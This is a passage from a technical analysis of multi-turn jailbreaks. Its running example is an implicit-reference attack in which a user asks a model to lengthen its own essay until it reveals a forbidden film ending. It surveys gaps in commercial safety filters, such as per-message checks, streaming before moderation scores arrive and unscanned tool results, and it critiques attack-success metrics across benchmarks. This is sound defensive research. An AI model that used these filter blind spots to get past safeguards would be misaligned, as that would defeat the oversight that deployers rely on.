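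A cleaner test would keep the follow-up fixed and change only what the filter reads. Each filter would judge the same follow-ups alone and with the conversation history, in both harmful and legitimate conversations. The tester would record the filter's verdict rather than look for apologies in the model's answer. Without the history, a follow-up that occurs in both kinds of conversation gives the filter the same input, so the same-words argument predicts the same verdict.

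### Why an output filter has a better chance

An output filter reads the second answer, y₂, which contains the harm, if there is any. When the film-club assistant writes that the purser killed the captain, a filter with a rule against film endings can block the passage without knowing what the member asked for, or whether the request was direct, indirect or spread over ten turns.

The same-words argument also applies to output filters, but the minimum error it implies is much smaller. A filter that reads only the answer classifies identical answers the same way, so its lowest possible error is Σ P(y) · min(p(y), 1 − p(y)), with answers y in place of messages u. An editing request doesn't show what the result will be, but the text of most answers is enough to determine whether it breaks a rule. The harmful share p(y) is therefore usually close to 0 or 1, and the sum is small.

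AWS's guide to the Bedrock filter includes a harmless demonstration in which the developer forbids the topic of heavy metal and then asks the model to list all genres of rock music. The request does not mention heavy metal, but the model's list is likely to, and AWS tells the developer to expect the filter to assess the output and respond. A filter that checked only the input would have to predict what the list would contain.

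An output filter can only detect what its policy describes. Standard categories such as violence, hate or self-harm do not cover film endings, so the cinema would have to write a rule for them. Text in a covered category can also pass if it falls below the filter's severity threshold. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform set this threshold for each category of harmful content, and the "High" setting flags only the most severe text, so a rewritten passage of medium severity would pass. Customers can also have the filter annotate a model's output without blocking it, but then the application has to act on the annotation.

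Moderation scores can also arrive too late. OpenAI offers an option to return them with a generated answer. The model still writes its answer as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to check the scores before showing the answer to anyone. If the application streams the answer, the scores arrive only when the full text is available, so an application that displays words as they come may show the whole passage before it receives the scores that flag it.

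Filters that check the assistant's answers also produce different false positives. OpenAI warns that a refusal or another cautious answer can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful subject. If the assistant replied that it could not reveal who killed the captain, a crude filter might block that reply. A filter that reads only the answer can also miss harmful answers that make no sense without the request.

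### What commercial filters score by default

Whether a deployed filter is limited to one message at a time depends on its settings, and the large providers' documentation shows that there is no common default. Both the text a filter can read and the part it judges matter, because a filter may read a whole conversation and still judge only the last message.

Microsoft documents the narrowest default of the services compared here. According to its guide for the classic version of the Foundry portal, the safety system in Azure OpenAI's Chat Completions interface checks the latest user content for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The optional Prompt Shields, which look for attacks on the model's instructions, check the same text. In the film club example, the default input filter would check the follow-up but not the essay. Microsoft's platform can separately filter the model's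 final output, so the rewritten part would still be checked if the customer has set up a filter there.

Amazon's Bedrock filter does the opposite by default and checks the whole conversation, unless a developer tags part of it. The Strands Agents setting for checking the latest message adds such tags, so most of the checks no longer read the essay. Bedrock's default has gaps too. AWS states that a guardrail configured for this interface does not evaluate the results that an application's tools return to the model. If the text behind "the third part" came from a document search instead of the assistant, the filter would skip it.

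Several services let the developer choose how much of a conversation to check. OpenAI's standalone moderation endpoint accepts a string, a list of strings or a mixture of text and images, so a developer who submits only the newest message has built a per-message filter. OpenAI can also return moderation scores with a generated answer, with one result for the model's input and another for its output, but the guide does not specify how earlier turns affect the input score. A request to a newer Bedrock interface can contain one message or a sequence from a longer exchange, according to AWS's *Concepts* page. Google Cloud's *SanitizeUserPrompt policy* has a setting that specifies where Model Armor, Google's prompt filter, gets the user's text.

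Mistral and Meta both distinguish the text a filter reads from the message it judges. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists one endpoint for raw text and one for conversations. Mistral has recommended the conversational endpoint for chat applications because its model learned to classify the last turn in the context of the conversation. A Mistral tutorial mentions only that the service classifies the last user message, so a developer who read only the tutorial could easily mistake the endpoint for a per-message filter.

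Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the input of Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters. The developer places the conversation in a template with instructions to assess only the last message from the user or the assistant. To judge an answer, the guard must also receive the user's input, which Meta calls important context. When the guard judges a user's message, Meta specifies that "the agent response must not be present in the conversation". Meta probably means the answer to that same message, which should not influence the verdict on the request. A developer who took the sentence literally would remove all the assistant's answers, including the essay that gives the follow-up its meaning.

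| Service | What it judges | Whether earlier text can affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI chat (Microsoft) | Latest user content, with a separate check of the output | Not in the documented default for input |
| Bedrock Converse (AWS) | All user and assistant messages | Yes, unless the developer tags only newer text |
| Standalone moderation (OpenAI) | The text the developer submits | Only if the developer includes it |
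| Scores with a generated answer (OpenAI) | Model input and output, separately | Not specified for earlier turns |
| Conversational endpoint (Mistral) | The last turn | Yes, as context |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | The last user or assistant message | Yes, if the template contains it |
| Model Armor policy (Google Cloud) | Text from a place the developer names | Only if that text includes it |

A filter that judges the last message in context escapes the same-words limit, because the same follow-up after a different essay is a different input. It may still get the answer wrong. Running a per-message filter on each message separately does not supply that context. For the open-source chat checks that inspected only the last entry, abhisekmazumdar proposed scanning every user message individually. This would catch a forbidden request that an earlier version had skipped. In the film club example,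 though, the first request and the follow-up are each acceptable on their own, so the scan would pass both. It would also leave out the assistant's essay.

Builders can use the two film-club conversations to test whether their own filter takes earlier messages into account. They set a rule against film endings, then submit the same request for a longer third part twice, once after the essay that ends on the final scene and once after the essay that ends on the music. If the filter gives both requests exactly the same score, and does so for other similar pairs, the earlier text is either not reaching the filter or not affecting the score.

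## Why the model may comply although it has the whole conversation

When the film-club member asks for a longer third part, the model has the essay as well as the request, unlike a per-message filter. So if the model then names the murderer, it is not because it lacked information.

The model may have written the passage without detecting that it broke the rule, or it may have detected the violation and written the passage anyway. The passage looks the same in both cases, so researchers study what happens inside the model, or change its training and measure what improves.

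### Refusal training on single requests

Much refusal training uses single requests paired with good and bad answers. A harmful request in this data usually includes both the subject and the requested act, so a model can learn to refuse based on the request's wording. A two-stage jailbreak spreads that evidence over several messages, and the model may have seen few such conversations in training.

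Several comparisons show that protections that work on single messages weaken over a conversation. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested circuit breakers, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's processing when it starts to produce harmful text. They ran 20 automated, gradually escalating conversations for each of ten harmful goals. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against a Llama-3-8B model with circuit breakers and 64.2% without them. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average of 3.8% for single-message attacks. Because the attacks and judges differed, the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% is only a rough measure of how poorly the protection transfers to conversations.

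The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a similar gap. Human attackers succeeded over 70% of the time against defences that automated single-message attacks got past less than 10% of the time. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that six-turn dialogues raised the success rate by up to 44.8% in the five categories of harm where single messages succeeded least. Different tools wrote the single messages and the dialogues, so better writing may account for part of the increase.

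These results fit the idea that refusal training on single requests does not carry over to conversations. They would also fit any other explanation in which conversations are harder to judge.

### What changes inside the model

A language model processes text by computing a long list of numbers, called a representation, for each token at each layer of its network. A simple classifier can often identify from these representations what kind of text the model is processing. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained such classifiers on single exchanges, half harmful and half harmless. The classifiers correctly labelled over 99% of tokens in exchanges not used for training.

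They then took conversations that had ended in a harmful answer yₙ and varied how much of the history the model read before it. With the last k exchanges in the input, including the final one, the measurement was

h(k) = (tokens of yₙ that the classifier labels harmful) / (all tokens of yₙ).

The words of yₙ stay the same, so any change in h(k) comes from the earlier text. The share tended to fall as Bullwinkel and colleagues added turns, usually most sharply when they added the exchange just before the last. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the same content, the share rose in every case. The classifier therefore rated the same harmful answer as less harmful after a gradual conversation than after a blunt request. This supports the view that the model fails to recognize the harm, and it helps explain why training on blunt requests transfers poorly. *GRAF* (2025) found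 a similar, slight shift towards harmless requests in two other Llama models.

The study's results also bear on the popular explanation that a model treats its own earlier text as already approved. On this view, the film-club assistant assumes a longer version of the essay is acceptable because it wrote the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole history into one user message, which removed the markers that identify the earlier answers as the assistant's. The share of tokens labelled harmful hardly changed. When they blocked the earlier answers from influencing the final one, that share rose in some conversations and barely moved in others. The content of earlier answers can therefore matter, but whether they are marked as the assistant's seems to matter very little. If this holds for the film club, the member could have pasted in the essay with the same effect.

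That conclusion rests on five conversations, all successful attacks, and on two versions of one model. The attacks escalated over several turns rather than asking for an edit in the second turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier may be responding to some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. A useful control would put an unrelated, harmless conversation of the same length before the same harmful answer. If h(k) fell just as far, length would be the likelier cause.

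*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) found that a weak internal signal of harm helped cause compliance and was not just a by-product of it. The paper tested single requests whose form had changed but whose meaning had not. Classifiers trained on plain requests could still detect harm in the altered ones, though later in the network and less distinctly. When the model's internal values were replaced with those from the plain version while it wrote its answer, attack success fell by 50 to 60 percentage points. If conversations work the same way, the evidence of harm reaches the model but has too little influence on its answer.

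### Editing as a routine task

The model may also comply because the follow-up looks like routine editing. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared how often models gave harmful answers in different tasks. Average rates ranged from 32% to 51% for translating, polishing and summarising text that a user had supplied. They were 7.1% for writing on a given topic and 9.5% for writing in a given style, and in both of these tasks every model except Vicuna stayed below 1%.

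A model may therefore be more likely to comply with a harmful request when it is framed as a routine task, but the follow-up only partly resembles such a task. A translation repeats harm already in the text, whereas the film-club essay does not name the murderer, so the assistant has to supply the name from its training. In this respect, lengthening the third part is closer to writing on a topic, where harmful answers were rare.

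Wei and colleagues gave a broader account in 2023. They argued that training gives models several goals that can conflict, so a model may put the user's request ahead of a safety rule. Wu and colleagues use this idea to explain their attack. The follow-up explicitly asks the model to write more, but the reason to hold back is only in the earlier text.

If the goals compete, making the model more cautious should reduce both harmful answers and helpfulness. Yu and colleagues saw both effects when they instructed models to answer safely. Mistral's harmful answers to the CoSafe dialogues fell from 15.3% to 10.4%, and its helpfulness score fell from 8.41 to 7.69 out of 10. But a model that could not tell harmful edits from harmless ones would show the same pattern, because with more caution it would refuse more of both.

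### Why larger models did worse in 2024

Wu and colleagues ran their two-round attack on models of different sizes. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each attack succeeded and a keyword check to detect refusal wording. The number at the end of most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Attack success rate | Answers without refusal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-0.5B | 35% | 87% |
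| Qwen-2-1.5B | 67% | 92% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 81% | 87% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 77% | 81% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 92% |

The smallest and largest Qwen models both gave answers without refusal wording 87% of the time. If the smallest model had recognised the harm more often, it should have refused more often. At least 52 of its 100 answers (87 − 35) contained no refusal wording but did not count as successes, compared with at least 6 for the largest model. These figures fit Wu and colleagues' explanation that the small model failed at the task rather than detecting the intent.

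Some doubt remains because a model can avoid harm without saying so, as the film-club assistant would if it added a paragraph on the theme of guilt. Asking the same models to lengthen harmless passages would show whether the small model can do this kind of task at all.

Wu and colleagues call the pattern reverse scaling, but eight models from three families are too few to establish a general rule. In the Qwen series, nearly all of the increase comes between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the rate rises by only one point from 7 to 72 billion. The LLaMA models differ by seven points on 100 requests, which could be chance. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models. Developers may also change the data and safety training from one size to the next, so size may not be the only difference within a family.

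In more recent tests, by contrast, attacks succeeded less often on larger models. Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues (2026), in a paper that shares the name *TRACE* with the one by Miah and colleagues, ran seven multi-turn attacks on models before retraining them. The attacks' average success rates were 62% for Gemma-3-1B, 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, 56% for Qwen-3.5-9B and 47% for Qwen-3.6-27B. The baseline figures for a fifth model are identical to Llama's, probably because of a copying error. The models come from different families and periods, so these results do not show that size protects a model either.

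### When the earlier text helps

Two models gave harmful answers less often in Yu and colleagues' dialogues than on single prompts. LLaMA3's rate fell from 34.9% on single prompts to 11% in dialogues. Mistral's fell only from 16.6% to 15.3%, a difference of about 18 answers in 1,400 that may be due to chance. LLaMA2's rate rose from 14.5% to 39.4%.

Yu and colleagues give refusals as a second reason, besides the extra context. LLaMA3 declined particular questions, and its helpfulness score dropped in most categories. Both reasons could hold, since the context may have led the model to refuse. A model could also refuse more often because a sensitive topic had come up several times. Testing it on harmless dialogues about the same topics would distinguish these two causes of refusal.

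LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 come from the same developer and received the same dialogues, but their results changed in opposite directions. A conversation therefore does not weaken safety in every model, and the difference may come from how each was trained.

### Training on conversations and on the inside of answers

If the main problem were a lack of conversations in the training data, adding them should go a long way towards fixing it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained two models on multi-turn attacks mixed with an equal share of ordinary dialogues. Their model first writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. In one version, a simple rule rewards the final turn:

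R = 1 if the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows; otherwise R = 0.

For comparison, they also trained the same models on the same data to imitate safe answers, without the decision step. The table shows results on CoSafe and on a set of human-written attacks, neither of which was in the training data. The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

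| Model and training | Safe answers, CoSafe | Safe answers, human attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 84.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 88.5% | 55.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, decision first | 98.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 82.6% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 88.5% | 35.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, decision first | 99.3% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

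Imitation helped, so a lack of multi-turn attacks in the training data was probably part of the problem. *MUSE* (2025), which also trains on such attacks, supports this. Its attack success rates were up to 24% lower than with standard preference training, and the method worked on a larger model and on a second model family. But in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the explicit decision improved results on CoSafe far more than imitation did. When they removed the decision from the Llama model but kept the assessment, the data and the reward, the model was less safe under human attacks than the original model.

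Ma and colleagues explain this with a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Once an answer opens by complying, the model continues much as it would have without safety training. A longer third part naturally opens with a sentence about guilt, and by writing that sentence the model has already begun to comply. If the model writes its decision first, it makes a judgement before it reaches that sentence.

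Even without training, the format raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe CoSafe answers from 82.6% to 96.4%, so the model could recognise much of the harm once it had to state a verdict. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 7.2% to 14.8%, which means some of the gain was general caution.

The choice of judge affects all of these percentages. Ma and colleagues' judge classified 15.1% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers on CoSafe as unsafe. Song and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and got 6.3% with one judge and 45.6% with another.

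Training on conversations may not be necessary to make a model more resistant to multi-turn attacks. Li and colleagues used 400 single harmful requests, each with a safe and a rejected answer. Standard preference training compares the two answers as wholes, while their method works on individual tokens. It gives more weight to tokens in the safe answer that lead into a refusal, and it lowers the probability of selected tokens in the rejected answer, along with likely substitutes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of the seven multi-turn attacks fell from 59.9% to 27.1%. Standard preference training on the same requests left it at 58.9%, and adding only the token weights brought it down to 41.3%.

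So the number of turns in the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the same single requests protected conversations well or hardly at all, depending on what the training changed inside the answers. Li and colleagues also derive a condition for this kind of transfer:

risk after training ≤ [1 − ρ · (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L.

B is the risk that the original model would pose in the conversations the new model meets. ρ is the share of B that comes from situations matching a training example with the same harmful intent, and Δ is how strongly training suppresses harmful tokens in those examples. ε limits how far the risk in a conversation can differ from the risk in its matching example, and L is any new risk elsewhere. If L is zero, the bound falls below B only when ρ is positive and Δ is greater than 2ε. For example, with ρ = 0.8, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the bound is about 0.49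 · B. If ε rises to 1, the bound equals B and no longer guarantees any reduction in risk. Implicit reference is a danger because it can make a request look very different from its plain version, which could make ε large. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues list Wu and colleagues' attack among their tests, so its ε is unknown.

Li and colleagues' results also test the idea that helpfulness and safety compete. The protection made their default model less helpful, as it refused 17.23% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 5.48% for the original Llama. With a different setting, their model refused 12.15%, close to the 11.75% for a model trained with a rival method, W-DOOR. Yet multi-turn attacks succeeded 31.32% of the time against their model with this setting and 59.28% of the time against the W-DOOR model. If safety depended only on how cautious a model is, the two models should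 have been about equally easy to attack, so much of the difference must come from how well each one tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

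## What the experiments measured

In 2024, two groups tested implicit reference on chat models and published very different attack success rates. Wu and colleagues reported an average of 91.75% over four models, while Yu and colleagues reported between 13.9% and 56% for five models on CoSafe. The groups used "attack success rate" for different quantities, so the figures cannot be compared directly. The models are also several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

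### Up to twenty attempts per request

Wu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, covering ten categories of harm. They allowed up to 20 attempts at each request, prepared a new first round for every attempt, and stopped as soon as a judge counted one as successful. For the main results, the judge was a LLaMA-3-70B model that labeled answers safe or unsafe. Its labels matched those of human judges 90.7% of the time.

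| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within 20 attempts | Within 20, with no refusal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 42% | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 49% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 94% | 90% |
| Average | 52% | 91.75% | 83.75% |

The 91.75% figure is the share of requests for which at least one of 20 attempts worked. It applies to an attacker who keeps trying and can recognise a harmful answer. A single attempt's chance of success is closer to the first-attempt average of 52%.

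The two averages together also show that the failures were not random. If every attempt had a 52% chance of success, whatever the request and whatever happened before, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

1 − (1 − 0.52)²⁰ ≈ 0.9999996.

If 20 attempts at each request were independent, the attack would almost never fail across the 400 pairs of model and request, but it failed on 33. Twelve of those failures were on LLaMA-3-70B. The attack's first-attempt success rate was lower on that model, at 42%, but 20 independent attempts at that rate would still have a 99.998% chance of at least one success.

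The explanation is that some requests are much harder than others. Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt at request i succeeds. The first-attempt rate is then the average of the pᵢ, and the rate after 20 attempts is

1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)²⁰.

Requests with a very low pᵢ hardly affect the first figure but account for nearly all the failures in the second. For example, if 8.25% of requests could never succeed and each of the others had a 56.7% chance per attempt, the two rates would be 52% and 91.75%, as observed. The real distribution is probably less extreme. Sexual content and physical harm, where the subject is hard to separate from the forbidden act, were among the categories with lower success rates.

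Retries also make it more likely that a judge's mistake will count as a success, because the search stops at the first answer labelled unsafe, even if the label is wrong. If the judge independently mislabelled each harmless answer as unsafe with a probability of 2%, a request that produced only harmless answers over 20 attempts would still have a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of counting as a success. The 90.7% agreement is consistent with a false-alarm rate of this size, but it does not separate false alarms from missed harm.

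A stricter judge, GPT-4, rated answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Its average success rate was 41.75% on the first attempt, about ten points below the other judge's. After 20 attempts, its average was 88.25% and the gap had shrunk to 3.5 points. Allowing many attempts can therefore hide a disagreement about what counts as harm. The effect is clearest for Qwen-2-72B, which GPT-4 scored at 28% on the first attempt and 81% after 20, compared with 49% and 90% from the other judge.

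The lower average, 83.75%, counts an answer as a success only if it also passed the keyword check for refusals. This makes it stricter but not necessarily more accurate, because the keyword check has the weaknesses described for the defence test.

When Wu and colleagues put the same requests to the models directly, an average of 0.25% succeeded, so the models did refuse the plain versions. Past Tense, an earlier single-message attack tested with the same judge and the same limit of 20 attempts, reached 27.25% on the first attempt and 61% overall. The two-round attack was clearly stronger, but it changes the form of the task and the number of rounds as well as the reference, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of implicit reference.

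### One answer per dialogue in CoSafe

Yu and colleagues gave all 1,400 dialogues to five open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters and collected each model's answer to the last question in each dialogue. They also tested the original single prompts. The harmful rate is the share of answers that a guard model labelled harmful.

| Model | Harmful rate, single prompts | Harmful rate, dialogues | Reported "attack success rate" |
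|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7% | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA2 | 14.5% | 39.4% | 56% |
| LLaMA3 | 34.9% | 11% | 30.5% |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% |

The harmful rate rose for three of the five models and fell for two. The average rose only from 21.6% to 26.5%, although LLaMA2's rate rose by 25 points and LLaMA3's fell by 24.

The last column gives the attack success rate. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 10 for harmlessness, and Yu and colleagues define the rate as "the proportion of decrease in harmlessness" between the single prompt and the dialogue. This could mean the share of questions whose score fell or the relative fall in the average score. LLaMA3's results fit the first reading better. Its harmful rate dropped by more than two thirds, so a 30.5% fall in its average harmlessness would be surprising, but 30.5% of its answers could easily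 have scored lower in the dialogue while most of the others improved.

On that reading, the reported rate is the share of questions that get a lower harmlessness score in their dialogue than when asked alone. A drop from 10 to 9 counts as a successful attack, even if nobody would call the answer harmful. GPT-4's scores also vary somewhat by chance, so the rate would be above zero even for a model that the dialogues did not affect. The harmful rate is therefore better for comparing with other studies.

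The models could write no more than 256 tokens, or a few paragraphs, so the results don't count harm that would have appeared later in a longer answer. Three people labelled a random sample of 100 dialogues, and the guard model's labels matched theirs more than 85% of the time. This is limited evidence that the guard model can recognize harm, because harmful answers were rare for some models. At Mistral's rate of 15.3%, a judge that labelled every answer harmless would be right 84.7% of the time.

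### Reference attacks beside six other kinds

Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on *SafeDialBench*, a benchmark that lets researchers compare implicit reference with other multi-turn attacks. It contains 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, each three to ten turns long, covering 22 everyday and specialised settings and seven types of attack. In the type they call a reference attack, the user gradually replaces the sensitive subject with neutral descriptions and pronouns.

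Human annotators played the user and steered each conversation, while GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM played the assistant. Experts then reviewed every dialogue twice. During the tests, each of the 19 models had to continue from the recorded history, so they all faced the same conversations.

Cao and colleagues compared the seven types of attack on four of the stronger models and found reference attacks among the least effective. The models kept high safety scores under reference attacks and gradual changes of topic, but scored lower under attacks based on false arguments, reversed purposes and role play. The ranking could differ for weaker models, which may handle pronouns less well or have less safety training.

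The benchmark's definition of success is also unusually broad. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored every turn from 1 to 10 on three abilities: identifying a risk, handling unsafe information and keeping a consistent position. Each dialogue received the score of its lowest-scoring turn, and anything below 7 counted as a successful attack. Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.6%, and GPT-4o had the lowest.

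A score below 7 does not necessarily mean that the model wrote something harmful. If the film-club assistant lengthened the third part without revealing the murderer but did not notice that the request came close to a spoiler, it could lose points for failing to identify the risk. Many scores were near the threshold. In the aggression category, for instance, all 18 models in the main results table averaged between 6.64 and 6.96 for identifying risks. A slightly more lenient judge could have changed the success rates considerably.

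Taking the lowest score also makes long dialogues look more dangerous. If each turn had an independent 10% chance of scoring below 7, a three-turn dialogue would fail 27% of the time and a ten-turn dialogue 65% of the time. Extra turns raise the failure rate much as extra attempts do in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

Cao and colleagues checked the automated scores against five human experts on 100 dialogues and found more than 80% agreement on each ability. This supports the general approach but does not show whether 7 is the right cutoff.

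### Why the three results can all be true

A reference attack performs poorly in SafeDialBench, while an attack by implicit reference succeeds on nine requests in ten. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differ in almost every respect that affects the outcome.

| | Wu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antecedent | A passage in the model's own answer | A subject mentioned earlier | A subject mentioned earlier |
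| Writer of the earlier answers | The tested model, in the main experiment | GPT-4 | GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM |
| Attempts | Up to 20 | One | One |
| Judge | LLaMA-3-70B or GPT-4 | A guard model for the harmful rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| What counts | At least one unsafe answer | A harmful final answer | A turn that scores below 7 |

The first row may matter most. In CoSafe and SafeDialBench, the user hides the subject but still asks for something about it, while in the follow-up of the two-round attack, the user asks only for an edit. SafeDialBench's result therefore suggests that replacing a name with a pronoun does little against stronger models, but it does not show how those models handle a request to expand their own text.

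Recorded histories and live first rounds also measure different quantities. Let h(u₁, y₁, u₂) be the probability that the second answer is harmful after a particular first answer y₁. A test in which the model writes its own first answer measures the average over all the answers it might write:

Σ P(y₁ | u₁) · h(u₁, y₁, u₂), summed over y₁.

A test with a recorded history measures h for one chosen y₁. Suppose the film-club assistant would decline to write the essay 40% of the time, and would reveal the murderer half the time when it did write the essay. A live test would measure a success rate of 30%, while a test that supplied the finished essay would measure 50%. A recorded history can also underestimate the success rate, if the model's own essays tend to come closer to the ending than the recorded one.

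Neither of the two 2024 studies isolates the effect of the reference itself. To do that, a tester would need three versions of each request: the explicit question alone, the explicit question at the end of a dialogue, and the same dialogue with the subject left implicit. Writing r₁, r₂ and r₃ for their harmful rates,

r₃ − r₁ = (r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂).

The first bracket is the effect of having a dialogue, and the second is the effect of leaving the subject unnamed. Yu and colleagues compared only r₁ and r₃, so LLaMA2's rise of 25 points could come entirely from the dialogue. For LLaMA3, the dialogue might have helped the model resist the attack enough to outweigh a real weakness with pronouns.

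### What happens when attempts and judges are the same

Two studies from May 2026 measured how much attack success rates depend on test conditions. The first, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), ran five published multi-turn attacks on four models, using 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. None of the five attacks isolates implicit reference, but the results show how much the reported success rate of the same attack can vary.

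Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, allowing up to 50 interactions per request. They then limited every attack to 10 interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with three judges that had to agree. The table shows the success rates against GPT-5.

| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
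|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Foot-In-The-Door falls from second place to last, almost entirely because of the change in judging. ActorBreaker loses more from the smaller budget. Crescendo moves from last place to second, although its own rate hardly changes. Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door rank ahead of X-Teaming and Crescendo in the original settings, but behind them when the budget is small and three judges must agree.

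The unanimous rule is deliberately strict, so it will miss some real successes. If each of three judges recognised 90% of harmful answers and their errors were independent, all three would recognise only 73% of them. The last column is therefore better for comparing attacks than for estimating how often GPT-5 would give a harmful answer.

In the second study, Song and colleagues reran the CoSafe dialogues on five newer models while building their own benchmark, MultiBreak. They ran each dialogue up to ten times and had two judges label the answers: Llama Guard (a guard model) and GPT-4o-mini (a general model given written instructions). An earlier comparison of judges on Llama-3.1-8B came from this experiment, and the full results show that the judges also disagreed on other models' answers.

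| Model | One attempt, Llama Guard | One attempt, GPT-4o-mini | Ten attempts, Llama Guard | Ten attempts, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12.7% | 23.5% | 34.0% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.9% | 34.0% | 16.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 45.6% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.9% | 55.7% | 13.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.9% | 55.2% | 4.4% | 66.3% |

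When Llama Guard is the judge, GPT-4.1-mini is the safest of the five models on one attempt and the DeepSeek model is the least safe. When GPT-4o-mini is the judge, the DeepSeek model is the safest and GPT-4.1-mini is the second least safe, by half a percentage point. The choice of judge therefore affects both how dangerous implicit reference appears and which model appears to handle it best.

Neither automated judge was clearly better when compared with human labels. Song and colleagues had people check a sample of answers to MultiBreak's own dialogues. The GPT judge agreed with them on 91.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers but only 13.4% of the DeepSeek model's. Llama Guard agreed on 79.2% and 77.2%, respectively, but it flagged 60% of the DeepSeek answers that people considered harmless. A tester therefore needs human labels for each model's answers, and preferably for each benchmark, before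 trusting an automated judge.

The repeated attempts show the same clustering as the 2024 experiment. With the GPT judge, GPT-4.1-mini's rate rises from 55.2% with one attempt to 66.3% with ten. If the attempts were independent, it would have reached 99.97%. The DeepSeek model's rate reaches 63.7%, compared with the 93% expected from independent attempts. Song and colleagues reused the same wording on every attempt, so these increases come only from the randomness in the models' answers, while Wu and colleagues also changed the first round each time.

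CoSafe's rank among multi-turn tests also depends on the judge. The experiment included three other existing collections. On one attempt, with Llama Guard as judge, CoSafe had the lowest success rate for four of the five models. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it had the lowest rate only for GPT-4.1-mini and the highest for the DeepSeek model. SafeDialBench's finding that reference attacks are comparatively weak would be more convincing if it held with several judges.

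The number of dialogues also overstates how many different harmful aims a test includes. After removing near-duplicates, Song and colleagues counted 961 distinct aims among CoSafe's 1,400 dialogues. Questions about nearly the same thing do not provide independent evidence, so CoSafe's rates are somewhat more uncertain than 1,400 dialogues would suggest.

### How much the extra turns add

A multi-turn attack gives the attacker more than one call to the model, which would be an advantage even if the earlier messages had no effect on the later ones. To measure what the conversation adds, a study has to compare multi-turn attacks with single-message attacks on the same requests, using the same judge and the same number of calls.

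Zhang and colleagues hold the judge and budget fixed, but their main experiments compare multi-turn attacks only with one another. The results show which attacks benefit from a larger search, but not whether several turns work better than several separate messages.

Song and colleagues compared dialogues with single messages and found that the dialogues succeeded more often, by a larger margin when they had more turns. But they used different tools for the two, as noted earlier, and included a dialogue in MultiBreak only if it had already succeeded often enough against a group of test models. They did not filter the single messages this way, so part of the measured advantage may come from the selection.

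The same selection partly explains MultiBreak's high overall attack success rates, such as 74.8% against GPT-4.1-mini on one attempt with Llama Guard as judge. These rates show that the collection is hard to resist, but they do not estimate how often an ordinary attempt at a harmful multi-turn conversation would succeed.

The 2024 baselines allow a rough correction for the number of calls. Past Tense succeeded on an average of 27.25% of requests with one call to the target model, while the two-round attack succeeded on 52% with two. Suppose an attacker used two calls for Past Tense instead. If p is its success rate on a model, two attempts can succeed on at most

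1 − (1 − p)²

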